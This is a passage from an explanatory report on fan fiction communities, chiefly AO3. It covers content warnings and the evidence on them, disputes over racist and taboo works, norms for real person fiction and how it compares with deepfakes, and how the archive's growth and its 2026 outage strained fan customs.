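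The study also left out authors who declined to warn and gave no violence label. An earlier version, *Trigger Warnings* (Wolska, Schröder and colleagues, 2022), noted that this opt-out makes it impossible to know how many works on AO3 are really violent.

Readers don't agree on what needs a warning either. Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024), in *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, had three people judge each of 4,135 five-sentence passages from AO3 stories. The judges imagined being a reader who had lived through, say, a death, and decided whether that reader would need a warning. All three said yes for 9 percent of the passages, all three said no for 54 percent, and they split on the other 37 percent. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. For abduction, the subject of Mara's optional tag, it was 0.25.

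The researchers used keywords to find passages likely to be upsetting, so these percentages don't describe ordinary stories, and a five-sentence passage is harder to judge than a whole plot. But unanimous votes went mostly to extreme passages, full of slurs or gore. This gives some support to AO3's practice of intervening in clear cases and otherwise trusting the author. It also means Bea can't count on a writer to choose the same labels she would.

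### Avoiding a story and coping with one

People who defend content warnings usually say that warnings help some people avoid upsetting material and help others prepare for it and so cope better. Psychologists have tested both claims.

The main summary of the research, *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023), combined the results of 12 reports. Researchers typically warned people before showing them something unpleasant, then measured reactions such as anxiety or heart rate. Warnings didn't change how people felt about the material afterwards or how much they learned in educational settings, but they reliably made people more anxious while they waited to see it. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* describes an earlier set of six experiments with college students, in which warnings were also neither meaningfully helpful nor harmful.

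So the evidence is against the claim about coping. If Bea reads on after seeing a death warning, she'll probably be as upset as she would have been without it.

Findings on whether warnings lead people to avoid content are mixed. In some experiments warnings made no difference, and in some circumstances they made people more likely to look. According to SciTechDaily, the researchers suggested a "forbidden fruit" effect. Some of the US social media users interviewed for *Understanding the Perceptions of Trigger Warning and Content Warning on Social Media* (2025) also suspected that vague warnings could tempt people to look further. That is a reason to worry about the opt-out label, which is deliberately vague.

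These results don't apply well to AO3's filters. In the laboratory, a person sees a warning and then has to decide whether to look. When Ana excludes kidnapping, the software removes those stories before she sees their titles, so she has no temptation to resist. She also has millions of other works to read, while a person in an experiment usually expects to see whatever the researchers show. The case for AO3's labels therefore rests on readers using filters to avoid stories, a use the experiments tested least.

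Figures from AO3 don't fill this gap. In the random sample from the violence study, stories with the warning had a median of 1,088 visits and those without had 1,074, so the warning doesn't seem to drive away readers in general. But the violent stories were more than three times as long, and may have gained visits for other reasons. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) collected nearly 46 million interactions between readers and 306,111 AO3 works, and compared the kudos (AO3's version of a like) on works with and without each warning. Kudos come from people who opened a story and liked it, so they don't show how many others filtered it out.

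There is also little research on what AO3's readers think of the labels, but complaints offer a hint. Over 15 percent of the complaints Policy & Abuse receives each year are about content that users find offensive but the rules allow, which would be around 7,000 in 2025. Some of those users may have missed a label or met a theme that has none. Others, judging by the arguments in fandom, saw the label and thought the story shouldn't exist.

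### Racism and the 2023 campaign

In May 2023 fans ran a campaign called End OTW Racism. For about two weeks, supporters put its slogan in their usernames and on new fanworks. They wanted the OTW to act on commitments it had made in 2020, including hiring a diversity consultant. They also asked for better protection against racist harassment and for a policy on extremely racist works.

Readers who want to avoid racist stories on AO3 depend on voluntary tags, which are less reliable than the mandatory label for character death. Writers generally know when they have killed a character, but a writer who makes the only Black character in her story a thug without thinking about it won't tag the story as racist, because she doesn't believe it is. The tags that do exist are more likely to mark stories that portray racism deliberately, and these may be the ones that worry readers least.

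The OTW's reply, in effect, is that volunteers couldn't enforce a fifth warning fairly. In a study by Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues, judges agreed more about racism than about any of the other seven subjects. The agreement score was 0.52 for racism and 0.41 for violence, which does require a warning on AO3. This is weaker evidence against the OTW's reply than it seems, because many of the racism passages contained strong slurs, which are easy to recognize. The researchers also had one person's racism judgments redone because they clashed with the other two people's. Volunteers could probably enforce a label for slurs and violent racist abuse. The OTW has the better argument on stereotypes, which readers also complain about.

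AO3 also suggests that readers mute an author or check the notes and tags that other people have attached to their bookmarks of a story. That puts the work on the readers who are already the target, and somebody has to read the story first.

The campaign did not change what AO3 accepts. The OTW's board approved new terms of service in November 2024 that clarified the rules without altering which works are allowed. According to AO3's 2025 policy posts, volunteers won't remove fiction that promotes oppressive viewpoints, but a slur against another user counts as severe harassment, which anyone may report. This distinction between attacking a user and writing an offensive story works in most cases, but it is weakest when somebody posts a story to insult the fans who will come across it.

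### Tags as excuses and as weapons

AO3's rules let readers criticize even a tagged work harshly in comments or bookmark notes, as long as they don't attack the author. An author may still feel that nobody is entitled to object to a story she has tagged, and use "don't like, don't read" to dismiss a reader who says that a plot is demeaning. Authors can also delete any comment on their own works for any reason, so they control which comments stay on the story's page.

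Tags can also be aimed at people. Many fans care intensely about which characters should be a couple, and some use their tags to insult fans of a rival pairing. Policy & Abuse counts a tag like "X/Y shippers are creeps" as harassment, and does not accept joking as an excuse for threats. Mocking the characters is allowed. Inaccurate tags alone are not harassment either, so a writer can tag a story with a rival pairing that barely appears in it, and fans of that pairing will have to scroll past it.

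AO3 also bans callouts like those on Tumblr, whatever the target has done. This protects people from pile-ons, but it removes from the archive one of the main ways fans enforce their unwritten rules. Volunteers enforce the minimum set by AO3's written rules, and a reader who wants more than that can ask politely, block or leave.

Both versions of the violence study warn that software for automatically labeling distressing content could also help someone find it and send it to vulnerable people.

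### Readers who want bans instead of labels

Some fans think certain stories should not be on AO3, however well their authors label them. Since the mid-2010s they have argued about this with other fans, mainly on Tumblr and Twitter. They are called anti-shippers, or "antis", and their opponents are called pro-shippers, after "shipping", the fan word for supporting a romance between two characters. Both groups tend to be young and politically progressive, and each accuses the other of harassment.

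Anti-shippers object most to sexual stories about underage characters, incest and rape. They argue that such fiction makes abuse seem normal, that abusers can use it to groom children, and that it hurts survivors. Labels address only part of this, because a warning would not stop a story from changing how people who choose to read it think about abuse.

Pro-shippers reply that writing about a crime doesn't endorse it, and that some survivors read and write these stories to make sense of what happened to them. The experiments on content warnings can't settle the dispute, because they measure distress and not whether fiction changes how people behave. Whether it does is the main question, because the reader's consent would be a poor defense if reading such fiction made abuse of someone else more likely.

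AO3's policy posts say that US law generally permits fiction about these subjects, and that users elsewhere are responsible for obeying their own laws. FIRE, a US free-speech group, reports that calls for censorship within fandom are growing louder.

Bans also face a practical objection, even from someone who finds the stories repellent. Volunteers would have to decide which works to delete, and fans disagree widely about where the line is. During the run of the cartoon *Voltron: Legendary Defender* (2016–2018), some fans condemned a romance between two of its heroes, aged 18 and 25, as pedophilic. A volunteer who misjudges a story under the present rules can add an unnecessary label to it, but the same mistake under a ban would delete the story.

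## What rules do fans keep when they write about real people?

Fans call stories about real people real person fiction, or RPF. Most are about actors, musicians, athletes or people who make online videos, and they range from light comedy to explicit sex. Fans' rules on credit protect writers from one another, and AO3's labels protect readers, but neither does much for an actor who finds that strangers have written about his love life.

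Real person fiction (RPF) is the hardest case for fandom's customs because the person in the story never agreed to be there. A fan writer who dislikes an unauthorized sequel to her story can complain to people who know her and share her idea of good manners. An actor in an RPF story probably doesn't know it exists, and if he finds it, he faces a group he doesn't belong to and rules he didn't help make. Ellickson warned that a group's norms can serve its members at the expense of outsiders, who in RPF include the people being written about.

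Many fan writers consider fiction about real people unethical. Its defenders can point out that professionals do much the same thing. The television film *Two of Us* (2000) depicted a fictional 1976 reunion between John Lennon and Paul McCartney, who was alive when it aired. In the 1940s the Whitman Publishing Company sold children's mysteries starring Ginger Rogers and Betty Grable, although those books were authorized.

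### A ban and an open door

FanFiction.Net removed its section for real person fiction around 2002. Its guidelines now ban stories with "non-historical and non-fictional characters" and give actors and musicians as examples, so a story about Henry VIII is allowed but one about Harry Styles is not. The guidelines give no reason for the ban. The most likely reasons are fear of libel suits and the knowledge that some celebrities hate sexual stories about themselves, which also led other fan sites to refuse such stories. The legal fear had some basis, since a representative of the baseball player Andy Pettitte sent a cease-and-desist letter to another archive, FanDomination.Net, in 2003.

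The site still accepts stories about professional wrestling, the largest fandom in its "Miscellaneous" category. Wrestlers perform scripted characters, often under invented names, so a fan can plausibly claim to be writing about the character.

Writers who had lost a place to post their stories moved to smaller archives and LiveJournal groups, and later to AO3, which has had categories for real person fiction (RPF) since it opened. AO3's *Content Policy*, in force since November 2024, states that "Creating RPF never constitutes harassment in and of itself." AO3 said in a 2025 policy post that a story may be explicit or unflattering, and that its subject may be a minor or someone who isn't well known. AO3's reasoning is that fiction about real people is still fiction.

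The limits apply to what an author does to the real person outside the story. She may not encourage anyone to hurt him, and she may not publish his private information, such as the legal name behind a pseudonym if he has never connected the two himself. His birthday or home city doesn't usually count as private in stories about real people. AO3 lets authors dedicate a work to another user as a gift, and volunteers may treat it as harassment if an author gifts someone a story in which he is killed or abused.

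FanFiction.Net bans fiction about real people even if the subject approves, and AO3 accepts it even if the subject has publicly asked fans to stop.

### What fans ask of one another

RPF writers have customs that are stricter than AO3's rules, and the simplest is to label the story as fiction. The media scholar Popova, in *Reading out of context*, describes disclaimers stating that the events never happened. One popular version tells anyone who found the story by searching for their own name, or for someone they know, to "please hit the back button now". AO3 also asks authors to use tags that distinguish stories about actors from stories about the characters they play, so that readers looking for stories about Thor don't get stories about Chris Hemsworth.

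Fans also expect writers to base characters on the star's public persona. They draw on interviews, documentaries and music videos to build a shared version of the star, which may differ from group to group. According to research that Popova cites, whether new information gets into the stories depends more on whether it fits this shared version than on whether it is true. Many fans say they "compartmentalise", keeping the character separate from the real person, but they don't always manage it. When a celebrity becomes involved in a serious scandal, fans may decide that it is too inappropriate to write about, which suggests that they don't think of the character as purely invented.

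Some groups object to any mention of a celebrity's real family, because celebrities sought an audience and their spouses, children and parents often didn't. Others object to particular plots, such as suicide or rape. These customs vary a good deal, and AO3 enforces none of them.

The custom that fans defend most fiercely is keeping their stories away from the people in them, which they call the fourth wall, a term borrowed from the theater. Fans should not send an actor a link, tag him in a post about the story or ask him about it at a convention. An author can also use the archive lock, which keeps a story out of search engines.

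People outside fandom don't feel bound by fans' rules about real people. In 2019 the HBO drama *Euphoria* included an animated sex scene between Harry Styles and his former bandmate Louis Tomlinson, presented as one character's fan fiction. Tomlinson wrote on Twitter that nobody had contacted him and that he hadn't approved it. Fans had been writing such stories for years, mostly among themselves, but HBO showed one to millions of people.

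### Passwords and coded names

Some fans go much further to avoid being found. When Led Zeppelin fanzines began printing stories about the band in 1977, writers gave Jimmy Page and Robert Plant names like "Tris" and "Alex". Japanese fans have an elaborate etiquette for avoiding notice. They call works about real people *namamono*, "raw things", and expect anyone who makes them to practice *kensaku-yoke*, or search avoidance.

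Writers replace the celebrity's name with initials, emoji, a pun or a nickname that only fans would recognize. They may post from a locked account, or on a site whose password is the answer to a question about the band. Fans take some of the same care with characters from live-action dramas, whom they call "half-raw" because the characters have a real actor's face. Someone who puts a full name in a public post can expect a quick rebuke.

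AO3's tags work in the opposite way, because wranglers link a singer's nicknames to one standard tag with his name in it. A fan who follows the Japanese custom might think this makes it too easy for the singer's mother to find the stories. Under the Japanese custom, though, newcomers may not learn about the code until someone scolds them for breaking it.

All these practices make it less likely that an actor will come across a story about himself or that a stranger will mistake it for a rumor. They also protect writers from ridicule and legal action. None of them involves getting the actor's consent, and the fourth wall rule forbids fans from asking for it. A fan who wants to write a sequel to another fan's story is expected to message the author and ask, but sending an actor the same kind of request would break the rule.

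How easily people come across a story can matter in court. In 2008 British prosecutors charged a man under the Obscene Publications Act over an online story about the kidnap, rape and murder of the pop group Girls Aloud. The case collapsed the following year, after a computer expert testified that only people looking for such material would have found the story.

### Streamers who talk to their fans

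The fourth wall is harder to maintain when the famous person uses the same online spaces as the fans writing about them. Streamers often do, because they broadcast live and answer viewers' comments as they go. Fans argued about this repeatedly over the Dream SMP, a private server for the video game *Minecraft* where a group of streamers improvised a long fantasy plot from 2020 onward. Most of them played characters who shared their online names, so a story about TommyInnit could be about a boy who fights in a war on the server or about the English teenager who played him.

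Fans disagreed about whether Dream SMP stories were real person fiction (RPF), and so about how AO3 should file them. AO3 was preparing changes to its Dream SMP tags in May 2022 but had to postpone the changes when an attacker began sending its volunteers threatening emails.

Fans also disagreed about permission. Several streamers told viewers what they would accept, and fans collected these statements into lists of "boundaries". Dream, the server's founder, said he didn't mind stories that paired him with his friend GeorgeNotFound. *Heat Waves*, a story that paired them, became one of the most widely read works on AO3.

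These lists resemble the blanket statements that podfic makers collect from authors. They come closer to consent than anything else in RPF, but they are still a weak form of it. Streamers make their living by pleasing fans, so saying "I don't mind" during a broadcast may be partly a business decision. A 16-year-old can't meaningfully agree to sexual stories about himself. AO3 also doesn't enforce the lists. Fans who found explicit fiction about a teenage streamer could criticize or mute its author, but AO3's volunteers wouldn't remove the story for that reason.

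### When other people called in the state

In late February 2020, a writer was posting a serial called *Falling* on AO3 and on Lofter, a Chinese blogging site, and sharing links to it on Weibo, China's main microblogging service. The story cast the actor Xiao Zhan as a prostitute who lives as a woman, in love with a schoolboy based on his co-star Wang Yibo. Some of Xiao's fans considered the story an insult to him and urged one another to report it and its hosts to the authorities. On February 29, AO3 became inaccessible in mainland China. New national rules on online content took effect the next day, so the reports may not have been the only cause.

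Readers who had lost access to the archive blamed Xiao's fans and then Xiao himself, although he hadn't asked anyone to report anything. They boycotted products he advertised, and his management company apologized.

The links on Weibo took the story to people who adored the actor and hated the pairing, so keeping it from Xiao himself would not have prevented the dispute. Ordinary sanctions could not settle it either, because the writer's readers liked the story and criticism from a rival group of fans would have done little harm to her standing with them. The objectors therefore turned to an authority that could stop her whatever her readers thought. That authority also cut off every other fandom on AO3, including people who had never read anything about Xiao Zhan.

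South Korea's dispute began in January 2021 with a petition on the president's website to punish people who wrote sexual stories about male K-pop singers, some of whom were minors. Within days it had passed 200,000 signatures, the threshold for an official response, and a member of parliament, Ha Tae-keung, asked the police to investigate. The industry had long tolerated fan fiction. SM Entertainment, one of the largest agencies, even ran a contest in 2006 for stories about its group TVXQ. But an agency's approval doesn't mean that the singer approves, particularly when the agency controls his career.

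That same week another petition demanded tougher punishment for sexual deepfakes of female celebrities, and it collected even more signatures. Many supporters of the first petition saw a double standard in condemning fake videos of women while excusing explicit stories about boys and men. Korean law already treated the two differently. Since June 2020 it had been a crime to make sexual fakes from a person's face, body or voice against their will with intent to distribute them, but this did not cover written stories, which use none of these.

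### How deepfakes resemble fan fiction

Popova made the most detailed comparison of sexual deepfakes and real person fiction (RPF), and also compared them with two other kinds of sexual material about celebrities. One was private photographs that hackers stole and published. The other was "manips", still pictures that put a celebrity's face on a pornographic performer's body. These were often made by people who also read or write fan fiction.

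| Material | What it is made from | What it suggests about the celebrity | How people treat outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen photographs | Private images | A glimpse of the real person | Spread them as widely as possible |
| RPF | Public facts and invention | An imagined inner life | Add tags and disclaimers |
| Manips | A face, another body and much further editing | Often the character the actor plays | Use characters' names and labels |
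| Deepfakes | Footage of public appearances and pornographic video | Little beyond sex | Add watermarks and titles that say "fake" |

Popova studied two websites where people shared deepfakes, one of which held about 2,000 videos. The makers put celebrities' faces, taken from interviews and other public appearances, onto bodies from commercial pornography, and usually kept the original performer's voice. Nothing in the videos referred to the celebrity's personality or life, so Popova doubts that viewers wanted to feel close to the real woman, which may be what people who seek out stolen photographs want.

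The makers also marked their work as fake. Some put the word "fake" in a watermark, which would remain if someone copied the video. Users of one forum hosted their videos on an outside site, where strangers might find them, and more often used titles there such as "Not Emma Watson". Popova concludes that they were trying to keep the videos among people who understood what they were.

By that standard they were following at least two of RPF's norms. But containment often failed, since one of the videos was on the outside site's front page when Popova looked, under "most popular". The groups also had little of the social life that gives fan norms their force. Even the most discussed videos on the larger site had fewer than 30 comments, mainly requests for more or remarks on technical quality. A fan who writes about a band for the same few dozen readers has friends to lose if she sends a story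 to the singer. Somebody who posts a video for strangers to rate has less at stake. (How communities that make AI images enforce their own rules is a separate matter.)

Popova set aside whether celebrities experience the videos as a violation, so the analysis can't show that labeling makes them acceptable. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) argues that the main harm comes from making and circulating sexual images of someone without her consent, and that deceiving viewers is secondary. That is a reason to think labeling doesn't make the videos acceptable, since a watermark deals only with the deception.

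### The case for treating them alike

People who want to treat deepfakes and real person fiction (RPF) alike can draw opposite conclusions. The lenient conclusion is that both are forms of fantasy. The Centre for Free Expression's *Indicting Deepfakes* (2023) questions whether criminal law is the best response to deepfake pornography, and suggests that people could also understand it as sexual fantasy, remix or celebrity fan art. The paper accepts that the person depicted may find it distressing.

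The philosopher Carl Öhman calls the underlying problem "the pervert's dilemma". Most people think it is wrong to make a sexual deepfake of someone but acceptable to have a sexual daydream about her. Yet if the maker keeps the video secret, it is hard to say what he has done to her that the daydreamer hasn't. Writing real person fiction falls between the two, because the writer puts a fantasy into words and usually shares it.

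The strict conclusion is that both need consent. Benn's *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* (2025) makes the most careful argument for part of this. She begins with people secretly filmed having sex. They were wronged because they agreed to the sex but nobody asked them about the recording, so sexual images need separate consent. She then argues that edited images need consent too, since people have doctored photographs since the 1850s and no sharp line separates a retouched picture from a deepfake. Anyone who uses an ordinary photograph of a woman to make a pornographic one therefore needs her permission for that use.

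Benn concludes that "Fictions can wrong real people", but her argument is about images and may not extend to RPF. She thinks a picture can be "of" someone by being recognizable as her or by deriving from a photograph of her. A story names its subject but isn't made from a photograph of him. Benn considers whether intending to depict a particular person might be enough without a photograph, and leaves the question open. If it is enough, her argument would also apply to explicit RPF, because its writers always intend to depict a particular person.

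Her argument does seem to apply to one common habit, putting an actor's publicity photograph at the top of an explicit story. The definition of pornography she adopts depends on how most of the intended audience will probably use the material, so a photograph that is innocent in a magazine can become pornographic in another setting. A fan may therefore need the actor's consent for the picture, even if she doesn't need it for the words.

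### The case for treating them differently

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, argues that a deepfake takes control of a person's face and voice in a way that a drawing or a daydream does not. We act in public through our faces and voices, and software can now use recordings of them to manufacture new performances. He compares this to forging a check. If a man owes you £50 and you forge his signature on a check for that amount, you receive only what he owed you, but you still wrong him because the payment was his to make. A deepfake similarly makes someone appear to act when he hasn't chosen to, even if nobody ever sees it.

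Kirkpatrick argues that drawings interpret a person and don't use his actual face or voice to simulate his presence. The same seems true of stories, because readers of a novel about an actor can tell throughout that somebody else made up his words.

However, Kirkpatrick states the interest broadly. If people have authority over their likeness and "other identifying aspects of their identity", that authority should cover their names, which fans use. He avoids condemning ordinary portraits by narrowing the claim to the use of faces and voices as raw material for software. This may not persuade readers who don't already feel that a secret deepfake is wrong, and he admits that intuitions reach a stalemate here.

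Öhman's example of a secret deepfake is also awkward for fans, who often defend real person fiction (RPF) by saying that its subjects will never see it. If that were a complete defense, it would also excuse a man who makes a deepfake of a colleague and keeps it on his own computer. Fans who condemn him need another reason to excuse themselves, and the best one available is that their stories describe a person rather than simulate him.

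A more practical reason to treat stories and deepfakes differently is that few people will mistake a story for a recording, whereas a realistic video can look like evidence once someone removes the title. This makes deepfakes more useful for blackmail or for ruining a career. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes a similar distinction, since it criminalizes publishing realistic sexual fakes of identifiable people without their consent but doesn't apply to written stories.

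RPF can also do harm, mainly when readers stop treating it as fiction. Some fans came to believe that Tomlinson and Styles were secretly a couple, and Tomlinson has said the constant scrutiny made the two of them warier around each other. In this case the second norm, writing only about the persona, had broken down.

Deepfake pornography and sexual fan fiction about real people also differ in their targets. Benn cites a 2019 count by the security company Deeptrace, which found that 96 percent of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99 percent of those used women's faces. Women write most fan fiction, and much of the sexual fiction about real people is about men. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Introducing the pervert's dilemma*, Öhman suggests that deepfake pornography may harm women as a group, even where it doesn't directly harm the individual. That would explain why people react differently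 to the two genres, but it gives little reason to object to sexual content about a 17-year-old male idol. Kirkpatrick objects that a secret deepfake of a rich, straight white man would wrong him too.

These arguments support treating written RPF more leniently than sexual deepfakes of adults, but they don't show that RPF is harmless. They also don't justify AO3 treating a story about a child, or about a private person who never sought an audience, like one about a film star. A site could refuse sexual stories about living minors without judging anyone's taste, although volunteers would still have to decide whether some stories were about a streamer or the character he plays.

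Realistic images are still dangerous when a loyal member of the community makes them. Li and Pang (2025) found this in *This is a deepfake!*, a study of fans of Thai television dramas about women in love. In 2023 a blurry nine-second clip appeared to show one of the stars kissing a man. Many fans had imagined her and her female co-star as a couple in real life, and some insisted that the clip was a deepfake. About a day later, a fan-made version was circulating that gave the woman the face of the star's manager, to show how easily anyone could fake such a clip.

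Fans liked the manager and shared the video as a joke, adding that he and the actor made a perfect match. Two days later, the star apologized in a video and said that someone had filmed her without her consent, which meant the original clip was genuine. The parody was meant to win an argument, but after that argument ended, people who disliked the star kept using images from the parody to attack her and mock her manager, who was hardly a celebrity.

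## Do the norms survive when the audience grows?

Fans worked out most of their customs in groups small enough for a newcomer to watch and learn before she joined in. AO3 outgrew that size long ago. It opened in November 2009 with 347 users and had at least 5.9 million in July 2023, according to Digital Arizona News' *AO3, the popular fan fiction archive, hit by a DDoS cyberattack*, a copy of a news report. In late October 2026, AO3's home page listed 12 million. If these figures are right, about half of all accounts are less than three and a half years old.

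The number of works has grown more slowly than the number of accounts, from 6,598 at the opening to about 7.9 million public works in August 2021 and 18.8 million in October 2026. AO3 had about 19 works per account in 2009 and now has fewer than two, partly because early members brought years of old stories with them. The drop also suggests that many people now open an account mainly to read, and others read without one. In 2025 users added nearly 2.6 million works and opened nearly 2 million accounts, and the site had nearly 40 billion page views, according to ABC News' *Fans cheer as popular online platform for spinoff stories nears full return* (2026).

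A newcomer can learn the customs by watching other people only if most of them already know the customs. When half the accounts are recent, many of the people she copies may be as new as she is.

Readers also have less contact with writers than they once did. On LiveJournal, a story and the conversation about it often sat on the same page. AO3 hosts the stories, but much of the conversation happens on Tumblr, Discord and TikTok. In *The Endless Appetite for Fanfiction*, the journalist Elizabeth Minkel (2024) describes an influx of readers who have few ties to the fandoms they read about and think of stories as "content". She writes that "fanfiction scales—but participatory fan communities do not". These readers have nobody to teach them the customs and little reputation to lose if they break them.

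None of these figures shows that people break the rules more often than they used to. Most new readers may simply read.

### Rules that keep people safe

When people break a custom, some fans suffer more than hurt feelings. In *Social Norm Vulnerability and its Consequences for Privacy and Safety*, Dym and Fiesler (2020) studied when the norms that protect fans from exposure and harassment fail. Dym interviewed 25 fans by voice chat or instant message in the summer of 2018. The researchers had recruited them through Tumblr, Twitter and a popular fandom podcast. The interviewees were 18 to 40 years old, all used Tumblr, and 21 made fanworks. Only four said they were heterosexual.

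Fans described much the same rules however long they had been in fandom. The main one was to keep fandom inside fandom by respecting pseudonyms and not sharing people's work with an audience they didn't choose. One illustrator, who was openly queer on Tumblr but not at home, worried that a popular drawing might end up in a BuzzFeed article, where relatives could recognize the style and trace it back. Others feared losing their housing if their families found out what they wrote or drew.

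Dym and Fiesler's idea of norm vulnerability is that rules like these protect people only while others know the rules, share the values behind them and use sites that let people follow them. Outsiders often don't know the rules. One interviewee's friend appeared in a picture on a fan convention's photo page, kissing her girlfriend. A reporter ran the picture in a local newspaper without asking either woman, which outed the friend.

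Software can weaken a norm even among people who know it. On LiveJournal a fan could lock a post so that only chosen friends saw it. Tumblr had no such setting when Dym did the interviews, so fans wrote "please don't reblog" on personal posts, which still had a reblog button. Anyone who missed the note, or ignored it, could send the post to thousands of strangers with a click.

Ten interviewees had also seen fans break the community's own norms or quarrel over enforcing them. When a woman with more than 20 years in fandom unknowingly broke one group's rules on Tumblr, a member treated her as a beginner and threatened to publish her personal details. Another interviewee admitted taking revenge on some people who worked for an actor and had harassed her friend. She knew that they wrote real person fiction about the actor, so she reported them and got them fired, which she later regretted.

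A larger audience makes ignorance of the rules more common, but that last case has nothing to do with growth, since she knew the rule and could have followed it.

The study can't show whether things were getting worse. It was done once, before AO3's most recent growth, and it drew heavily on Tumblr, which gave communities almost no tools for enforcing rules. Only a few interviewees had suffered a serious breach of privacy themselves. Most told stories about friends or acquaintances, which are a poor guide to how often breaches happen.

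### How few people can change a convention

Newcomers may break a rule out of ignorance, but if enough of them follow a different one, the old members may adopt it too. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues tested how many people it takes to change a group's convention.

Researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired the players and showed each pair the same picture of a face. Both players typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they didn't. Players saw only their own partner's answers, yet each group settled on a single name. Then people working for the researchers began using a new name and stuck to it whatever their partners did. The old name survived when this committed minority was smaller than about a quarter of the group,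 but most of the other players switched when it was larger.

The threshold is sharp because each player who switches makes the next switch more likely. Suppose 24 players call the face Emma. As in the researchers' mathematical model, each remembers a limited number of rounds, say 12, and uses the name she has heard most often in them. She will switch to Lucy if at least seven of her last 12 partners said Lucy.

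| Players who say Lucy | Chance that a given partner says Lucy | Chance that at least 7 of 12 partners did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 who never give in | 3 in 23 | About 1 in 3,600 |
| 6 who never give in | 6 in 23 | About 1 in 55 |
| The same 6, plus 3 converts | 9 in 23 | About 1 in 7 |

Increasing the minority from three to six makes a switch about 65 times as likely. Over dozens of rounds somebody will probably switch, and after three people have switched, the rest tend to follow quickly.

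This result doesn't show that AO3's old customs were doomed once newcomers passed a quarter of all accounts, because fandom differs from the experiment in several ways. The players had no reason to prefer one name to another, while fans who expect others to ask before copying a story care which norm prevails. Players could earn money only by matching their partners, but someone who downloads a story to read in bed doesn't need to match anybody. Everyone in a laboratory group could also meet everyone else, whereas fandom consists of thousands of clusters that may never hear of one another. Most importantly, the committed minority in the experiment had one alternative and never wavered, while newcomers to AO3 arrive separately and many of them want to fit in.

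The experiment makes it plausible that a custom could look stable for years and then change within weeks. It also suggests that a determined minority of experienced fans could in principle keep an old custom alive or bring one back.

### When custom becomes code

A single user sometimes breaks a custom so thoroughly that persuasion is useless. In early 2021, readers of stories based on the Chinese television drama *The Untamed* kept running into *Sexy Times with Wangxian*, a long serial whose author had given it well over a thousand tags. Readers on phones had to scroll through screen after screen of tags to reach the next story. The tags also made the serial turn up in many searches, and each new chapter moved it back to the top of the list.

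The author had broken no written rule. Fans had a custom of tagging what mattered, but AO3 had never limited the number of tags. Complaints didn't persuade the author to shorten the list, and some readers wrote code to hide the story for themselves. Later that year AO3 announced a limit of 75 tags per work, counting fandoms, relationships, characters and additional tags together.

The tag limit solved the problem without requiring anyone to agree about manners. It also restricted writers who had done nothing unreasonable, such as someone who keeps 60 short pieces from 40 fandoms in one work. The limit was possible only because software can count tags. No program could enforce the custom behind it, which is that tags should help readers, so a writer can still list 75 useless ones.

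AO3 has also given users more ways to deal with unwelcome people themselves. A user can mute someone to hide that person's works and comments, or block them from commenting on her works and replying to her comments. Authors can accept comments only from logged-in users, approve each comment before it appears, or turn comments off. These settings matter more as the audience grows, because many newcomers don't know that fan writers generally expect praise and welcome criticism only when they ask for it.

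The drawback of blocking is that it doesn't teach people the norms. A user who is blocked for leaving a harsh comment may never find out what she did wrong, and other readers don't see it happen. Dym and Fiesler recommend replying to such a comment with an explanation of what people expect, so the newcomer can do better next time. That takes patience, and a popular author may face the same conversation every week, while blocking takes a few seconds.

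Volunteers handle what individuals don't. The Organization for Transformative Works has about a thousand volunteers running all its projects, and AO3 now has more than 10,000 accounts for each of them. Policy & Abuse received 47,500 complaints in 2025, or about 130 a day.

Tag wranglers have a similar problem. Up to 2021, writers used an average of nearly seven free-text tags per work, and about one in every five or six was a new wording. If those rates still held in 2025, that year's works would have added around three million new tags. The real number is probably lower, since writers reuse common tags, but a thousand volunteers couldn't read every new tag closely even if they all worked as wranglers.

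### Two weeks without the archive

On October 29, 2026, AO3 went offline with a notice about maintenance that should have taken 12 hours. After a day of investigation, the OTW said there had been a security incident and repairs would take two to four weeks. The longest previous outage is thought to have lasted 30 hours, during an attack in 2023 (Minkel, 2026, *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction's Deep Divisions*).

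The first reactions to the outage were mostly practical. Cole (2026), in *Wake Up Call*, spoke to a writer who planned to stockpile chapters for her readers and another who moved to a different site. A third had no good place to post the next part of a 130,000-word *Pokémon* story, because the beginning was on AO3 and newcomers on Tumblr couldn't have read it. Some authors shared links to their own drafts. One writer took the outage as a reminder that stories can disappear, and advised readers to download what they loved.

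For years, readers had used the download button on every AO3 work to save copies for e-readers or accessibility tools. Within hours of the news, fans were pooling their saved copies in shared Google Drive folders. Prada (2026), in *What Happened to AO3?*, describes lists of links to these folders and people swapping PDFs. Others looked for old copies of AO3's pages on the Internet Archive, which began to strain the site. By the second day, whole substitute archives had appeared. Cole (2026), in *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It*, reports that one of them, ao3.life, had 126,592 visitors and more than 2,000 removal requests before its creator took it down after a day.

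Authors objected loudly, but not to every kind of sharing. *Avery Pushes Archive Of Our Own Ao3 Website Backlash* (Reed, 2026) retells a WIRED interview with Avery, who writes about the hockey romance *Heated Rivalry*. She didn't mind readers passing her stories around privately or asking her for a copy, but she objected to giant public libraries that anybody could add to, partly because "one bad actor could put malware in that drive". Some readers had messaged her demanding to know where they could now find her work.

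After Avery complained, ao3.life and SquidgeWorld, an established fan archive, removed copies of her stories. A representative of SquidgeWorld's parent site said it takes down works posted without the author's permission. Archive Salvation, which ran one of the large drives, said it gave authors a way to have their stories removed. On November 3, one of its moderators announced that hackers had got in and the drive was no longer accessible.

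According to *AO3 Returns After 'Security Incident' Took The Fan Fiction Website Offline* (Carpenter, 2026), the OTW advised readers on November 1 not to download files from just anyone, to ignore offers of private access, and to assume that any supposed AO3 mirror is fake. This advice was about safety and didn't settle whether a reader who already had a story could give it to a friend.

Fans had no agreed answer to that question. Dym and Fiesler point out that fandom values both preserving stories and letting people control their own work, and that orphaning a story, which removes only the author's name, is a compromise. Authors couldn't orphan their stories during the outage, and each side could appeal to a real custom. People who filled the drives were preserving stories, and those who objected were defending an author's right to decide where her work appears.

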